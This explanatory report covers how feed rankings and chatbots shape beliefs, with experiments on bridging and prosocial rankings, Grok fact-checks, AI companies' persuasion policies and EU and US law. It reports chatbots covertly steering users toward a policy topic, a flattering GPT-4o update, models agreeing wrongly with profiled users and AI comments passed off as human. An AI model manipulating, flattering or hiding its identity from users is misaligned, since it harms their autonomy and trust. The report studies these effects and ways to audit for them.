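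Fact-checks by chatbots can change what people believe. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that chatbot and professional fact-checks had similar effects on the accuracy of people's beliefs. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. In an earlier experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that an LLM's checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Results from one model may not apply to others.

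None of these studies tracked people's beliefs as they moved from their own feeds to a chatbot, so they don't measure the combined effect. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to use a ranked feed, a chatbot, both or neither. Suppose that, compared with the group that used neither, fear of crime was 4 points higher with the feed, 2 points higher with the chatbot and 9 points higher with both. The combination would have added 9 − 4 − 2 = 3 points beyond the separate effects. With 2,500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of this estimate would be 2 × 25/√2,500 = 1 point, so even an experiment with 10,000 people could easily miss an added effect of one point.

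### Whether chatbots could weaken feeds instead

Chatbots might also reduce the influence of feeds. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rumor could learn that a post is false, follow a link to a better source and spend less time scrolling.

Chatbots show little sign so far of replacing social media. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) supports this, but it covers people looking for answers, so it doesn't show whether chatbots have reduced idle scrolling.

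The case for chatbots as a source of corrections is stronger, mainly because they are fast. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that Grok typically answered within three minutes. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write corrections, and X displays those that other volunteers rate as helpful. On posts that users had asked Grok about, displayed notes typically took 21 hours to appear. Wack and Warren found a displayed note on only 3.3% of the posts that users had questioned, and X never displays notes that confirm a post is true.

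Few people see Grok's corrections, however. The typical reply had 44 views, and 77% of users asked Grok only once, though Bobek and colleagues collected their data soon after X introduced the feature. By contrast, anyone who sees a post can read a Community Note displayed under it. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that people used Community Notes less after the chatbots arrived. If chatbots caused that decline, they may have replaced some widely visible corrections with ones that few people see. But Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no less likely to receive a helpful note.

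Chatbots don't reliably send people to better sources. Only 30% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren studied named a source or gave a link, while most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches. Users who ask Grok about a post on X depend on Elon Musk's companies for both the feed and the answer. One might not correct a slant in the other, but a link to an outside source would at least let users check for themselves.

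## Whether better design and rules can reduce the harm, and at what cost

Defenders of engagement-based ranking often argue that a calmer feed would drive users away. If they are right, a company that calmed its feed on its own would lose business to its rivals, and only a law binding every company would help. Researchers have tested the argument by changing people's feeds and recording their opinions and how long they stayed on the platform.

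### How bridging works

The best-known alternative is bridging-based ranking, which favors posts that people on different political sides approve of. Ordinary ranking adds up reactions, so a post can rank high because one side loves it. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and its software predicts these reactions to two posts.

| Post | Democrats who would like it | Republicans who would like it | Average | Product |
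|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a Republican senator | 60% | 4% | 32% | 0.024 |
| Report on a new clinic for veterans | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.063 |

Sorting by the average ranks the attack first, but sorting by the product of the two shares ranks the clinic first, because a low share on either side lowers the product.

A platform can do this without knowing anyone's party. X's Community Notes system, which Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, cites as a use of bridging, infers the divide from the volunteers' own ratings. Its published formula predicts each rating as

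rating = *μ* + *u* + *n* + *v* × *w*

Here *μ* is the average rating, *u* is how generously this volunteer tends to rate, and *n* is how helpful people find the note regardless of their views. The numbers *v* and *w* place the volunteer and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is high when the two match. The software estimates all of these from past ratings and displays notes with a high *n*. It attributes most of the praise from one camp to the product of *v* and *w*, so that praise does little to get a note displayed.

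The argument for ranking posts by approval from both sides is that attention brings money and power. *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, describes platforms' recommendations as a system of rewards for society that now favors divisive behavior. But both sides can approve of something false, and a bridging feed could hide a minority's fair complaint if neither party has taken it up.

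### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested alternative feeds for six months, twice as long as the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 American adults used Facebook, Reddit and X with a browser extension that sent the top posts to the researchers' server and displayed the posts it returned. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among academics.

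| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not detectable |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, for example, liberals took conservative positions | Not detectable |
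| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones an LLM expected both parties to value | Not detectable |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

All five estimates pointed toward less polarization, though the study was too small to show that any ranking worked better than another. Together, the rankings lowered the polarization index by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by an average of 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Part of that change came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which some would not consider an improvement.

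Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for other groups, wellbeing or knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. They had named ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no real effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Most of the rankings were designed to change polarization, which makes the polarization result more believable, but that result only just passed the threshold.

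The effects on use were also small. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. In the title of its announcement of these results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge claimed that polarization can fall without reducing engagement. Stafford objects that engagement did fall on two of the three platforms. He guesses that X had become so infuriating that users found a calmer feed a relief, but the researchers say they can't explain the pattern. Losing 22 seconds a day per user would endanger a company much less than people usually argue.

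Diverse Approval was an exception, because it reduced time on X. It was also the ranking closest to bridging as in the clinic example, because it was based on approval from both parties, while the study's two bridging rankings were based on constructive language. The evidence that a better feed can keep its users is therefore weakest for the best-known proposal.

People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 SD), mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from accounts people didn't follow, and may have pushed out posts they valued. The researchers had no time to try several versions on users and fix such problems first, as a company normally would before a launch. Only about 40% of the participants answered the final survey, though the share was similar in every group.

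### Moving hostile posts up and down

A shorter experiment on X produced a similar result by targeting hostility directly. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) studied 1,256 American users during the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study the next year as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

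An LLM scored every political post for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, support for political violence and biased judgments about politicized facts. Posts that expressed at least four counted as polarizing, and made up 10.6% of what people saw at the start. After leaving the feeds unchanged for three days, the researchers altered them for a week.

In one group, researchers moved polarizing posts far down people's feeds, which cut exposure to them by 91%. These people became 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than a control group (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1). In a parallel experiment, the researchers inserted polarizing posts from other participants' feeds, which raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 degrees cooler (0.2 to 4.8). The modest increase had as large an effect as the almost complete removal, which is odd, but the intervals are wide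 enough that the true effects could differ greatly. The changes also shifted people's anger while scrolling by about five points out of 100, but not the emotions they reported after the experiment.

The preprint found no detectable change in time on X, visits, likes or reposts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the version in Science, reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile political posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. The preprint's estimate for likes is also lower for this group (4.15% against 4.96%), but the difference could be due to chance. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but polarizing ones drew no more than moderate political ones. If that is generally true, a platform would lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with civil ones, and more by removing politics altogether.

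The experiment also helps explain why chronological feeds did not reduce polarization on Facebook in 2020. Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) that changing how much animosity people see has a measurable effect, while changing which side's posts they see often does little. A chronological feed still includes hostile posts from the accounts a person follows.

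### Why researchers disagree about two degrees

Both teams express their results as years of growth in affective polarization. It has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 degrees with two and a half years of growth, and Piccardi and colleagues equate theirs with three. The comparison makes the effects sound large partly because the yearly growth is so slow. It also makes them look more certain than they are, since the confidence interval around Piccardi's three years runs from about 11 weeks to nearly six years. Piccardi's figure measures only warmth toward the other party, while Stray's also includes cooling toward one's own.

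Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted one of their rankings. They were able to change feeds only in desktop browsers, while most people scroll on phones, and a platform-wide change would also give people who post a reason to write differently. They add that one-off exercises, such as watching a video, reduce polarization by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely.

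There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect. Both experiments took place around a bitter election, and Piccardi's team accepted only people whose feeds already contained some politics. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American in *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time. People could also learn what the software rewards and write posts that sound compassionate but are as partisan as before.

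### Ranking posts by whether they make people more accurate

A feed can make people friendlier without making them better informed. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) tested both outcomes on a miniature platform. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. The researchers then showed 1,000 others a feed of three posts and asked about their beliefs before and after.

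The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* reports that a feed of posts approved by the reader's own political side left people more polarized and less accurate than any other ranking tested. They still rated its posts as more insightful. A bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together on some topics. An "intelligence-based" feed, which favored posts expected to improve the group's accuracy, led to better factual judgments than random or engagement-based order.

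The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) is more cautious, reporting "partial support" and effects that varied by topic. Three posts are also far fewer than people see in an evening's scrolling. The worst ranking also differed from X's, which weights replies heavily and so shows people many posts they want to argue with. The experiment is better evidence about feeds that show people what their side already thinks.

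An intelligence-based feed did best on questions with a known answer. To use one for ongoing debates, a platform would have to estimate which posts bring people closer to the truth before the answer is known.

### Rules for chatbots

The most obvious rule for chatbots is to require accuracy. Telling GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by more than half and had little effect on its success in debunking them. But a chatbot that follows this rule can still select true statements that favor one side, and a rule that only covers individual claims doesn't prevent that.

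Steering that is too rare to change many opinions can be easy for independent auditors to detect. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, the biased assistant brought up universal basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who sent it 1,000 similar questions would expect 34 mentions, give or take 11. If an unbiased assistant raised the subject in 0.5% of conversations, the auditor would expect only five. Detection depends on the test questions resembling what people ask and on the chatbot responding to the auditor as it does to everyone else.

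Slanted answers to political questions take more work to detect. An auditor can send matched requests, such as the best case for a carbon tax and the best case against one, and compare the quality of the replies. Anthropic published such a test in November 2025. Equal treatment is a sensible aim for a carbon tax, but a chatbot that argued equally well that the moon landing happened and that it was faked would also pass. Auditors also need to test chatbots with stored information about invented users, because personal profiles made models wrongly agree with users more often.

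Disclosure takes little effort, but its benefits are uncertain. Telling people they are talking to a machine made no difference in some experiments, and in Geoff Tomaino's it made them argue less and change their minds more. Disclosing the chatbot's purpose might help more, since people could then leave, but it would not protect everyone who stayed. The voters in the overt conversation about basic income could easily tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and their views still moved ten times as far as those of the voters it steered covertly.

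Companies could measure whether a chatbot helped people as well as whether they liked it. For example, a company could randomly give users one of two versions, then ask them a week later whether they regretted following any of its advice and test what they had learned. These answers would arrive more slowly than thumbs-up ratings and from fewer people, so the company would learn less from each month of use. It might also have to reject the version that users rated higher, as OpenAI said it would after the flattering update to GPT-4o.

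### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous abilities in its models, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced it that April and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would address the risk through its Model Spec (the public description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

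Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had dropped persuasion even from the list of abilities it would study. His objection looks stronger after the experiments of 2026. Even when a model has a rule against manipulation, a capability test shows how much damage it could do if someone got around the rule.

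The latest Model Spec, introduced in October 2026 in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, comes closer to addressing flattery. It says models should be honest about what they know and strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", in the words of Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what the user really wants. For example, a model should give someone about to send an angry email a chance to reconsider, then provide the email if they still want it.

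OpenAI's red line against using its models for large-scale manipulation, which the Chinese developer site CSDN reprinted, predates the update, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines haven't changed. OpenAI says its current models don't fully meet these aims, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

In September 2025, Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's framework by adding harmful manipulation to the abilities that its Frontier Safety Framework tracks. It defined this as the ability to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 safety policy because it considered the subject too poorly understood. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic instructs the model not to influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason.

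These documents are a poor guide to how the models behave. When Costello and colleagues asked four models to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the only one that usually refused, even though OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework.

### European law

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

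Proving all of this would be hard in most of the cases researchers have studied. A chatbot that talked a cautious saver into a ruinous investment might qualify. One that nudged millions of users slightly toward a policy probably would not, because nobody could show who had changed their minds or what harm they had suffered. A separate rule, in force since August 2026, requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

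The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors that determine how they rank their feeds. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, assess each year whether their systems endanger elections or public debate, reduce the risks they find, and give approved researchers access to data. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop switching Dutch users back to the ranked feed after they had chosen one without profiling. That December the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

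The right to a feed without profiling gives people more control, but the experiments suggest it won't change their opinions much. Turning off the ranking had no detectable effect on political attitudes on Facebook, Instagram or X. The duties to assess risks and share data could matter more, because they let outsiders test rankings that users can't choose.

### American law and free speech

US law gives platforms much more freedom. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show and in what order are generally protected speech. It left open whether this covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior and don't apply the company's own standards. Ranking purely by engagement might therefore have weaker protection than ranking by a company's view of what is worth reading. But a law that required bridging would replace the company's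 judgment with the government's, and courts would probably be skeptical of that.

Courts also disagree about whether people can sue platforms over their recommendations. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from most liability for what users post. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were TikTok's own speech. In 2025, a federal appeals court in Richmond ruled that the law did cover Facebook's recommendations. State laws restricting engagement-ranked feeds mostly cover minors.

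States have regulated chatbots mainly by requiring disclosure. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive someone into buying something or to influence a vote. The AI comments on Reddit were also passed off as human, but not to sell anything or influence a vote, so a similar law might not have covered them. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not human. California began requiring a similar notice in January 2026 where users could be misled.

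Rules about content face stronger objections. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material, ruling that the law violated free speech. The law is less settled on whether a chatbot's words count as protected speech. In May 2025 a judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that early stage that they do, and the parties agreed to settle before any court gave a final answer. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users have an interest in hearing arguments that the government dislikes.

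### Who decides what is accurate

Someone has to apply an accuracy rule, which is easy when the question is the date of an election but hard when it is the effects of a minimum wage. Even professional fact-checkers often disagree about the same post. A regulator with the power to fine a company for false answers could also punish true ones that embarrassed the government. A cautious company might respond by having its chatbot refuse all political questions, including useful ones about where to vote.

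Leaving the decision to companies also has problems. OpenAI says that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But any company that defines an unbiased answer already makes some of these judgments, and it has its own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its aims.

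Alternative rankings also involve political judgments. The software in the X experiment moved down posts such as those calling for the other party's members to be imprisoned. Many such posts are only abuse, but some may concern a politician who has committed a crime. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that they left every post in the feed because of concerns about censorship. However, a post still loses most of its audience if few people scroll far enough to see it.

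Bridging avoids a central judge of truth by counting approval across groups, but someone still has to choose those groups or write the software that infers them. Another approach is to let users pick or create their own rankings. Members of Stray's team are building GreenEarth, open-source software that would allow this on Bluesky and related apps. But most people may never use that option. On X, where switching to a chronological feed takes one tap, most participants in the 2023 experiment had kept the default.
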